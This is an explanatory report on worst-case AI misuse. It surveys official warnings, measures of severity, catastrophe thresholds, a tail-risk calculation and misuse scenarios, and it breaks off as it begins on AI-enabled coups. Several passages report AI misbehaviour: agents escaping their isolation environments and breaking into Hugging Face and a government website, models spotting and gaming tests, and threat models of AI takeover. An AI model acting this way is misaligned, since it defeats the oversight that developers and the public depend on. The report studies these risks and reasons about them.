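# Worst-case AI misuse beyond weapons: what the most extreme harms would be and who is responsible for anticipating them

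## The harms officials name, and what they say lies beyond them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm or gain power illegitimately. Those who misuse AI range from individual fraudsters and blackmailers to criminal groups, terrorists and states. Concern about misuse has grown with general-purpose AI, which can write text, produce images, program and operate a computer, where older software did one job. The same skill can often be used for good or harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that writes working code can help to write malicious code, and one that summarises scientific papers can help someone to plan an attack.

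Their report is the closest thing to a shared official account of AI risk. Governments initiated it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel, though its findings do not necessarily reflect those governments' views.

When ministers and company heads talk about AI misuse, they tend to list a few harms, with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks at the top. Their wording often hints at something beyond these harms, but what it hints at varies.

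### Misuse, loss of control and unintended harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into three groups by source. Malicious use covers scams, blackmail and other crime, attempts to manipulate people, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability, such as inventing facts or producing faulty code, and loss of control. Systemic risks are harms that follow from wide use of the technology, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

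The groups differ by intention. In misuse, a person wants the harm, or wants power and accepts the harm. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, who cannot reliably direct or stop it. In the remaining cases, nobody wants the harm and no AI system is pursuing it.

Speakers at the United Nations made much the same distinction from the start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI threatened stability through "its potential for misuse and its unpredictability", according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*. According to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, a 40-member scientific panel that the General Assembly had set up the year before warned in July 2026 of AI's "potential use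 as a destructive tool", its effects on social, economic and environmental systems, and the difficulty of controlling it.

Some incidents do not fit neatly into either misuse or loss of control. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) exploited a software vulnerability and escaped the environments meant to isolate them. Some of them shared information and took on different roles, as WVIA's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) recounts, and the episode ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone wanted the break-in, so it was not misuse. It looks like loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and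 here there was a path. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had defended itself with the help of a Chinese AI model, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

If someone had sent the same agents out on purpose, the victim would have seen much the same attack, but it would have counted as misuse. The categories are based on who intended the harm and don't indicate how severe it is, which is one reason a list of misuses can look complete without showing how bad they could be. The distinction matters more for prevention, because a company can try to stop a malicious customer by restricting access and watching for suspicious requests, but neither measure does much against a system that misbehaves inside the company's own test environment.

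### Why weapons and cyberattacks head the lists

Biological, chemical and cyber harms have known attackers and a traceable path to the damage, which other dangers mostly lack. Criminal groups and state-associated hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Someone who wants a biological weapon, for example, needs facts about a pathogen, then laboratory instructions, then materials and the skill to use them, and an analyst can ask at which of these steps a chatbot would help.

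Testers can then measure how much help a model gives. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing them before release, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Companies can respond to such results with specific measures and use them to set thresholds.

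People worry that mass manipulation with AI could change a whole society over years. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as text that people write, and Bengio and colleagues found that real use is documented but not yet widespread. But a laboratory study of a few thousand readers cannot show whether a society would change in this way.

By the end of 2025, where the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* stops, attackers were already using AI in cyberattacks, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. For biological and chemical harms, general-purpose AI systems could provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but it was hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still held people back.

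In 2026, some of the cyber harm that officials had long classed as misuse came from loss of control. A company's own agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described another such case, saying that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, as The Business Times reported. Biological weapons remained the standard example of deliberate misuse. Also in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited them to the Security Council and asked for international agreements banning the use of AI to develop them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

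Testing has meanwhile become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

The order of the usual list depends partly on severity, since a successful biological attack could kill enormous numbers of people, and a good deal on what testers can measure. A danger with no obvious culprit and no agreed test would be unlikely to make the list, however large it was. That is a reason to look for harms beyond the list, though it isn't evidence that there are any.

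### Incomplete, not the worst, or unknown

Official warnings about harms beyond those on the list make three different claims, often within a few sentences of one another. The claims are that the list is incomplete, that some unlisted harm would be worse than anything on it, and that the worst harm is unknown. For example, a town's flood plan might cover the river and heavy rain but omit burst water mains, which would do less damage than the river. It might also omit an upstream dam whose failure would be worse than anything in the plan. If nobody has surveyed the valley, the worst flood is unknown.

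The second objection implies the first, because a plan that omits a worse danger still omits a danger, but the first does not imply the second. The third implies neither, since a survey might show that the river was the worst danger all along.

**The list is incomplete.** Most official language supports only this claim. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union expressed special concern about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also where advanced AI might amplify disinformation. The words "such as" leave the list open. The countries also noted "the potential for unforeseen risks", but only from the ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. Elsewhere they wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".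 They did not rank the harms, and they may have expected the catastrophe in the domains they named, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

In a London speech on the eve of her attendance at the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, began with cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-formulated bioweapons, which she said "could endanger the very existence of humanity" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then turned to "additional threats". Her examples were an older person who loses a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a public that cannot tell fact from fiction.

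Harris was widening the list to include harms already happening to individuals and groups. Several of these, such as a benefits algorithm that fails its users, are unintended failures rather than misuse. She was not pointing to something worse than bioweapons. If anything, her speech suggests the opposite, because she had included human extinction among the named harms from the beginning, and no death toll could be higher. Disinformation comes closest to an exception, since she asked whether it was not "existential for democracy", but she presented it as a current problem and did not describe a larger outcome growing from it.

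Bengio and colleagues say they limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out some topics the 2025 edition had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. None of their eight sections on particular risks is about the seizure of political power or war between states, though a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews. The report is the fullest official survey, but some of its omissions are deliberate, so the absence of a scenario does not mean that the report found it unlikely.

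**Worse outcomes than those listed are possible.** The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came closest to saying this outright on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) first listed malicious use by terrorists, criminals and states causing "horrific levels of death and destruction", cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, disinformation, accidents and malfunctions, and AI's interaction with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics. He then said that AI's creators "themselves have warned that much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead".

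"Bigger" compares these risks with the harms in that list, and "existential" in this debate usually means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. But Guterres attributed the judgement to the people who build AI. He then endorsed it, telling the Council that leaving such risks unaddressed would be a dereliction of duty, but he offered no evidence of his own. He did not say what the bigger risks were, whether people or AI systems would cause them, or whether the risks "ahead" were new kinds of harm or the same kinds on a larger scale.

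His later statements are no more specific about misuse. In September 2026 he warned of a race to the bottom on safety that could end in "a gigantic disaster at global level". Business Standard notes that he had also called "runaway artificial intelligence" an existential threat, but that refers to loss of control rather than misuse. At another Security Council debate, which An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* reports in Vietnamese, he named three risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, the spread of false information, and an unchecked commercial and geopolitical race. He also described integrating AI with nuclear command and control as a recipe for disaster and called the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies worrying. Several of these dangers go beyond the usual short list, but he did not rank them against bioweapons.

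The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 produced stronger language, most of it from company heads. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He cited biological weapons and loss of control, so he was describing how severe familiar dangers could become. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also gave a more unusual warning against letting the power of advanced AI concentrate in a single company or country. WAM's *AI leaders urge UN safeguards to maintain human control over advanced systems* (2026) reports that warning, along with the position of the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, that governments could not leave the prevention of potentially catastrophic consequences, which he did not specify, to AI companies alone.

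Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's primary AI agency from 2024 to 2026, has been far more concrete, but about a different danger. He still advises the agency and sits on the board of the foundation attached to OpenAI. Speaking for himself, he gave three lectures in 2026 on the chance that AI systems take power from humans. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put that chance at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano discusses hacking, persuasion, drones and new weapons as advantages that AI systems would have in such a takeover. Two of the harms officials name are therefore means to a larger outcome in his account, and the same could be true when a person is giving the orders. But he is describing loss of control, so he does not count as an official who says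 that the worst misuse lies outside the list.

**The worst outcome is unknown.** This has become the most common claim in 2026. Opening the General Assembly's debate in September, Guterres said that AI was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences" (ITWeb, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*). He had told an earlier conference in Geneva that AI was spreading faster than anyone, including the people building it, could keep up with (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In 2023, the Bletchley signatories wrote that the capabilities behind the risks were not fully understood and were "therefore hard to predict".

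In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, made a remark that seems to go further: "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries." Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, quotes the remark from the Wall Street Journal. President Trump had just put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes as a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, though American officials now use the word loosely for advanced AI in general.

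In context, Clayton was arguing for winning a race. He had just said that the risk of not being first was high, and he added that being first would help America address both sorts of risk. He conceded that the government's list has gaps and located the danger mainly in rival states, but he did not say that the unidentified risks were worse than the identified ones. After the force's first meeting later that month, he named areas close to the familiar list: cybersecurity, essential services such as water and electricity, national defence, and communications networks. "Superintelligence amplifies those," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. This is a modest version of the claim that worse is possible, because it describes the same kinds of harm at a larger scale.

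His view of the law does not fit well with his own phrase. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in late September Clayton had argued that consumer-protection and product-liability law, together with existing agencies, can deal with AI-related harms. Liability law works best on harms that have already happened to someone who can sue. It offers much less protection against a risk that nobody has identified, and none against one that would destroy the courts.

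Officials who say they do not know the worst outcome have drawn opposite conclusions about policy. Guterres concludes that governments need common safeguards and a responsible pace of development. Clayton concludes that the United States must get there first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and opposed a global regulator. Not knowing the worst outcome is compatible with all three positions, so it gives little support to any of them without a view about what the unknown outcomes might be.

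Guterres's 2023 sentence is therefore the closest thing to an explicit official statement that the named harms are not the worst case. The Bletchley text ("hard to predict") and Clayton's remark ("unidentified") at most imply this, and a more cautious reading of each phrase fits the context just as well.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer that such warnings cannot be tested, because no event could disprove an official's claim that unidentified risks exist. A blunt Townhall article dismisses claims about imminent attacks by rogue AI as owing more to science fiction than to the actual state of the technology. It contrasts "concrete harms", which existing agencies can pursue, with a new bureaucracy built around hypothetical ones. The article is partisan, and its point about rogue AI is hard to reconcile with the break-ins of 2026, but the distinction between concrete and hypothetical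 harms is a serious one. Trump has gone further and called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX".

Some people who warn about these harms share the worry about evidence. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* criticises people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and calls parts of Amodei's description of more worried people a straw man. He thinks Amodei was trying to look like the sensible middle while discouraging others from speaking plainly. Asking for more evidence can be fair, but it can also be a convenient way to appear moderate.

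The objection is strongest against the bare claim that the worst outcome is unknown. It is weak against the claim that the list is incomplete, because a single unlisted harm would confirm that claim. The Hugging Face break-in is not such a harm, since the Bletchley signatories had listed "issues of control" three years earlier. The objection has moderate force against the claim that worse outcomes are possible. Nobody can run an experiment on a global catastrophe, but once someone names a scenario, others can check whether each step would work.

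Sceptics also question the motives of large AI companies that have called for regulation. Townhall sees an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump who leads the council now charged with a federal study of AI risk, has argued that companies worried about their unreleased models don't need anyone's permission to slow down. Clark replied that this is a collective action problem, because if one firm slows, the pressure on the rest of the industry remains. He added that Anthropic had slowed down several times before, but this is a weak defence of the company's sincerity because, as WVIA observes, he did not say what it had slowed, when, or for how long.

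Motive alone does not show that a warning is false, and the companies have different interests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his firm from the September calls for a slower pace. A government that wants to win a technological race also has its own reasons to play risks down. A more serious problem for the official statements is their reliance on industry sources. Guterres cited AI's creators in 2023, and in September 2026 he again appealed to concerns from "those on the frontlines of AI technology". Miliband urged governments to heed the warnings of technology leaders. When several officials repeat what the same few companies have told them, they add authority to the claim but no new evidence. Yoshua Bengio is a more independent voice, as an academic and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and told the Security Council in September that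 it faced "an unprecedented threat".

Clark conceded to an interviewer that "we don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying." Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, which leaves outsiders poorly placed to confirm or refute a warning. They also describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed while the harm develops.

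One way to narrow the disagreement is to ask for a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, and with what result. Clark outlined one in the same interview when he described misaligned agents that first hack computers and eventually try to take down the internet. A security engineer can dispute a scenario that specific, but can't dispute "unidentified risks" until someone identifies them.

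## What would count as the worst case

Guterres warned the Security Council in 2023 of "much bigger" risks ahead without saying whether he meant more deaths, a wider area or permanent damage. A harm can be severe by one measure and not by another. For example, a cyberattack can cost billions of dollars without killing anyone, and a government can oppress its people for generations without causing a single event that a disaster agency would record. Anyone who claims that some misuse of AI would be worse than a biological attack has to choose a measure of severity, and whether the claim holds depends largely on that choice.

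### Six measures of severity

Most official definitions start with deaths, which people can count and everyone considers important. But the same number of deaths is a larger share of a smaller population. *Malicious Use*, a chapter in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's (2023) overview of catastrophic AI risks, puts the Black Death's toll at 200 million and equates it to four billion deaths today, because far fewer people were alive then. A pandemic that killed 100 million people now would have half the Black Death's toll but kill only a little over 1% of humanity.

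Measuring harm in money captures damage that a death count misses, such as wiped bank records or a month-long power outage. But it gives less weight to harm in poor places, because the same flood costs more in a rich city than in a poor one, even if it ruins more lives in the poor one. Some losses, such as the right to vote out a government, also have no market price.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) brought geographic reach into the literature with a grid that sorts harms by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom reserved the name "existential risk" for harms that are both global and terminal.

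Bostrom later added duration by extending the scope axis beyond "global" to include harms that affect many generations and harms that affect nearly all future generations. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), reproduces this later version.

A harm's reversibility is different from its duration, though the two are easy to confuse. A dictatorship can fall after forty years, but a death, which takes only a moment, can't be undone. Grey and Segerie use reversibility to separate their two gravest levels of harm. They class AI surveillance that gives authoritarian governments control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, because societies could eventually recover. They class a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as existential, though it might use the same cameras and informers.

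Suffering is the hardest of the six to measure because it depends on how intense the pain is, how many people feel it and for how long, and there is no agreed unit. But leaving it out would be a mistake, because a death count does not capture the harm to a population that lives under torture. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, concludes that the most extreme forms of stable world tyranny could be worse than human extinction because of the suffering they would involve.

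### From 50 deaths to the end of humanity

Published thresholds for "catastrophic" harm differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The lowest is in California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

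AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archived copy, counts only three kinds of incident. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, a model acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, a model evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help does not obviously fit any of these, however much it costs.

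OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on severe risks, sets a higher bar. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also discusses models that could help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI expects that such a pathogen could cause millions of deaths, so "severe harm" covers death tolls that differ a thousandfold.

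In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković set the best-known threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review. An earthquake that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, but a flu pandemic that killed 10 million people would, even if some region escaped it. Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately left the range in between vague. Grey and Segerie use a higher threshold of about 10% of the world's population, or some 820 million people today. But they count people affected rather than people killed, so they can include the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million.

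In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk without numbers, as the risk of events consequential enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). Anthropic also avoids numbers in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), which uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company declines to adopt SB 53's definition for this purpose and addresses the law's thresholds in separate documents.

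Sources define "existential", the most severe category of harm, in two ways. The 2022 Act limits the word to human extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, as do Grey and Segerie, who cite Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone makes a poor definition, partly because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that should guide decisions, so the definition needs to specify that extinction comes early. Bostrom's wider definition also includes outcomes in which everyone survives, and the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an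 example alongside extinction.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Must the harm be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" (AGORA) | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | No |
| "Severe harm" (OpenAI) | Thousands, counting grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | About 10 million | About $10 trillion | No |
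| "Catastrophic" (Grey and Segerie) | About 10% of humanity affected | No figure | No |
| "Global catastrophic risk" in the 2022 Act (govinfo) | No figure | No figure | No |
| "Catastrophic risk" (Anthropic) | No figure | No figure | No |
| "Existential risk" in the 2022 Act (govinfo) | Everyone | No figure | Yes |
| Existential risk (Bostrom) | None necessary | No figure | Yes |

The thresholds for deaths and money do not rise in proportion. SB 53 pairs $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty, while Bostrom and Ćirković pair $10 trillion with 10 million deaths, or $1 million per death. These ratios were not offered as the price of a life, and SB 53 counts the injured as well as the dead. To move from the lowest numerical threshold to the global one, a purely financial disaster has to be 10,000 times larger and a lethal one 200,000 times larger.

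The legal thresholds mark the point where duties begin, such as SB 53's requirement that large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. They are not estimates of how bad AI misuse could get, and an incident that killed 60 people would fall under the same heading in SB 53 as one that killed six billion. The number is a drafting choice. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gave the threshold as more than 100 people, and by September 2025 the analysis gave it as more than 50, though nothing about the worst possible incident had changed.

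### A pandemic and a bloodless dictatorship

Which misuse of AI counts as the worst case depends heavily on how harm is measured, as two imaginary cases show. In one, terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills 100 million people, and the world recovers within a generation. In the other, a small group uses AI to take permanent control of every government without killing anyone.

| Test | Pandemic, 100 million dead, then recovery | Permanent world dictatorship, no deaths |
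|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | No |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Yes | No |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's figures | Yes | Not on deaths |
| Global catastrophic risk in the 2022 Act | Yes | Arguably |
| Existential risk in the 2022 Act | No | No |
| Existential risk in Bostrom's sense | No | Yes |

The dictatorship does not meet any test based on the number of deaths. It might not meet the financial tests either, because a regime that automated its economy could make its subjects richer. Anthropic's phrase fits it awkwardly, because a seizure of world power would certainly destabilise global systems at first, but after that the problem would be that nothing could change. It would meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophic mainly under "existential threats", and only if the company uses "existential" as Bostrom does.

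The dictatorship is worse on Bostrom's measure, and there is a reasonable argument for that view. The pandemic does its damage once, whereas the dictatorship governs everyone, more than eight billion people. Around 130 million more are born under it each year, which is more than the pandemic killed. The pandemic's survivors can also learn from it, build better defences and punish those responsible. Under a permanent dictatorship nobody could correct anything, including mistakes the rulers had not noticed.

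Still, the arithmetic overstates the difference between the two cases. The 100 million people in the first case die, but the subjects of a mild dictatorship may lead lives they are glad to have. Billions of people in history lived under rulers they did not choose, and few would say it would have been better for them to die. How bad the second case is therefore depends heavily on what the regime does with its power.

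The ranking also depends on the regime being permanent, which observers can only predict, whereas they can verify 100 million deaths. If the regime had a 1% chance of collapse each year, it would last a century on average, which is terrible but no longer existential on any definition. Ranking the two cases therefore requires evidence about whether AI could push that yearly chance close to zero.

Genocide is a difficult case for Bostrom's grid. Suppose a state used AI to find and kill every member of a people of five million. The toll would be far above OpenAI's line for severe harm but below Bostrom and Ćirković's line of 10 million, and the grid would class the genocide as a local harm because it targeted one people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that those who commit genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the earth, which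 fits Bostrom's own description of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential.

The objection stretches Bostrom's definition, which requires a drastic loss to humanity's future as a whole, since humanity has survived many genocides. But it exposes a weakness in the grid. A planner who looks only at the global and terminal corner would rank a genocide alongside a national recession on scope, and a sensible scale of severity should not rank them by scope alone.

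SB 53 applies its threshold to each incident separately, so it misses harm spread across many smaller attacks. If criminals used AI in a thousand separate attacks that each killed 40 people, 40,000 people would die, but none of the attacks would reach the threshold.

### Why rare incidents can dominate

A planner could accept that extreme outcomes are possible and still concentrate on ordinary ones because the extreme ones are so unlikely. Whether this is sensible depends on how fast incidents become rarer as they become deadlier.

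One way to compare them is through what Anthropic calls "expected" damages. An analyst multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. Take, purely as an illustration, all AI misuse incidents that kill at least 50 people, with a ceiling of 8.2 billion, which is roughly everyone alive. Suppose that their death tolls follow a power law. This is a pattern in which every tenfold rise in the toll divides the chance of reaching it by the same factor. Well below the ceiling, the chance that an incident kills more than *x* people is close to

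(50 / x)^a

where *a* is the exponent. (Some writers state the exponent of the underlying density instead, which is higher by one.) With an exponent of 1.1, each tenfold rise in deaths makes an incident about 13 times rarer. With an exponent of 2 it makes an incident 100 times rarer. For a toll above 10 million, 50/x is five in a million, and raising that to the power 1.1 gives about 1.5 in a million.

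The next step is to work out how much of the total harm these rare incidents carry. Weighting every toll by its probability and summing gives the share of expected deaths that comes from incidents above a threshold *t*:

(t^(1−a) − M^(1−a)) / (m^(1−a) − M^(1−a))

Here *m* is the smallest toll, 50, and *M* is the ceiling, 8.2 billion. The formula holds for any exponent except 1, where the calculation uses logarithms. For an exponent of 1.1 and a threshold of 10 million, the formula gives (0.200 − 0.102) / (0.676 − 0.102), or about 17%.

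| Exponent | Incidents that kill more than 10 million | Their share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 1.5 in a million | About 17% |
| 1.5 | About 1 in 90 million | About 0.2% |
| 2 | About 1 in 40 billion | About 0.0005% |

With the exponent at 1.1, half of all incidents kill fewer than about 94 people, but a few enormous disasters raise the average to around 470. With the exponent at 2, the average is only 100, and leaving out every incident above 10 million deaths would barely change it. The typical incident is similar in both cases, and the difference comes almost entirely from events that nobody has seen.

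Nobody knows the exponent for AI misuse, because there is no long series of mass-casualty incidents from which to estimate it. A longer record would be of limited help. Even if the true exponent were 1.1, a record of 10,000 incidents would have only about a 1.5% chance of containing one with more than 10 million deaths. The power law is also an assumption, and a single curve may not describe poisonings, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, which work in different ways. The 17% also depends on how large an incident can get, and would fall to about 8% if no incident could kill more than 100 million people.

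Critics have a good reason to distrust calculations like this. A large enough disaster can outweigh everything else even if its probability is tiny, and people can make tiny probabilities up. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites Ord's estimate that "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", or unknown dangers created by humans, have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. If that meant the death of everyone now alive, it would amount to about 270 million expected deaths. Someone who thought Ord a thousand times too pessimistic would still expect 270,000 deaths from dangers nobody has described, which is far above OpenAI's line for severe harm.

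The same reasoning can be used against precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments might respond to the threat of AI terrorism with intense surveillance, which could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. A critic of almost any precaution could assign a small probability to a similar outcome and conclude that the precaution was the greater danger. When both sides argue this way, the result depends mostly on which side imagines the worse outcome.

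Defenders can reply that leaving out the tail is also a guess. A planner who considers only incidents with tens or hundreds of deaths acts as though the exponent were close to 2, and has no more evidence for that than for 1.1. Some large disasters also have precedents that can inform an estimate of their probability. Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so an estimate for an engineered one can start from history. Anthropic similarly considers likelihood as well as damage, and gives lower priority to attacks that were rare or less damaging in the past unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

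This reply works for dangers described in enough detail to check, but it does little for wholly unknown ones. The sum shows that a small chance of an enormous disaster could matter more than a steady run of smaller ones, and so deserves investigation, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. The sum also leaves out a dictatorship established without killing anyone, because an incident with no deaths adds nothing to expected deaths, whatever the exponent.

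### The scenarios on offer

Two overviews together cover most of the misuse scenarios that researchers have proposed. Hendrycks and colleagues sort theirs by what people do with AI. Bioterrorists might use it to design or spread a pathogen. Others might deliberately release AI agents with destructive goals. Propagandists might use persuasive AI to spread tailored lies until people no longer share an understanding of reality. A government, company or small group might use surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons to gain and keep control of a society. They call this last kind "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by individuals and groups outside power.

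Martin sorts scenarios by how they end, leaving out takeovers by AI systems that act against their operators. If humans die out because weapons kill them in a war, the scenario counts as "war". If they die out because terrorists have such weapons, or because society has become too fragile to survive shocks, it counts as "decay". If humanity survives but a visibly horrible and stable social order permanently limits its future, it counts as "totalitarianism". In the remaining scenarios, such an order looks pleasant but something of great value is lost, for instance because conscious AI systems suffer. Martin calls these "non-anthropocentric disasters" and mostly sets them aside.

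| Martin's category | Example | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | A conflict over Taiwan escalates to AI-designed weapons | High | Moderate |
| Totalitarianism | A state with a lead in AI imposes its rule on the world | Moderate to high | Low |
| Decay | Cheap drones and bioweapons spread to small groups; failures cascade through automated infrastructure | Moderate to low | High |
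| Non-anthropocentric disasters | A comfortable society fixes flawed values for good | Unclear | Unclear |

"Severity" here means the chance that the scenario would end in existential catastrophe if it happened. Martin admits that he scored individual scenarios using intuition and judgement rather than rigorous evidence, so his ratings are best read as one informed person's first impression. He regards war as the biggest threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a short summary of his report, gives two reasons: new technologies have often proved destructive through war, and several AI-enabled weapons look feasible soon.

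Both reasons make war easier to analyse, but neither shows that war would be worse than a lasting tyranny. Martin's ranking shares some of the official lists' bias towards traceable harms.

The two schemes overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues give bioweapons their own heading, while Martin puts them under war or decay, depending on who uses them. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat mass persuasion as a separate danger, whereas Martin treats it as one way to reach either decay or totalitarianism. Martin also counts reckless use as misuse. Several of his decay scenarios, such as a rush to install unreliable AI in medicine and public administration, involve nobody who wants harm or power, so they are accidents under the narrower definition of misuse. Neither scheme has a heading for cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours suggests a reason, arguing that even the most damaging cyberattack would not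 come close to causing extinction by itself, though it might give attackers access to weapons that could.

AI researchers worry about more than weapons. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours describes, 73% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same share were this concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 79% were this concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. The question did not separate severity from likelihood, so a respondent could have chosen "extreme" for a moderate harm that seemed certain or a terrible one that seemed remote.

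Neither overview claims to be complete. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their examples are only those they can foresee, and that AI might help create dangerous technologies nobody can yet imagine. Martin started from a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among five named scenarios and a category for everything else. The median estimate for "other" was 20%, and respondents' median confidence in their answers was two out of seven.

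## Seizure of power by a small group

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. It is a clear example of what Hendrycks and colleagues call top-down misuse, because the people best placed to attempt it already run governments, armies or AI companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made the fullest case for worrying about it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought.

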